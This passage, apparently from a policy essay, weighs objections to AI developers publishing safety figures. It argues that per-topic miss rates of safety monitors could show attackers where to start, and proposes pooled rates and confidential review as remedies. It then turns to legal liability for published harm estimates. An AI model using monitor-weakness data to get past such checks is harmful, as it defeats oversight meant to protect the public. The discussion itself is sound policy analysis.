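Another objection is that publishing the figures helps attackers. Miss rates for each topic or type of disguise would show them where to start, and news of a detected bypass could alert others to it. A developer can keep those details private and still publish a pooled miss rate, as OpenAI did for its monitor. It can show the rest to reviewers in confidence. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review, and OpenAI let UK AISI see its monitors' reasoning.

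A company's lawyers may find liability the hardest objection to overcome. A developer that had published an expected toll of 780 deaths a year would have that figure used against it in court after an attack, while a competitor that never made an estimate could claim it hadn't known. This puts careful developers at a legal disadvantage if they are the only ones who produce estimates. A law could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to file an estimate with a regulator. It could also protect developers from liability for estimates made in good faith, while keeping them liable for poor safeguards.
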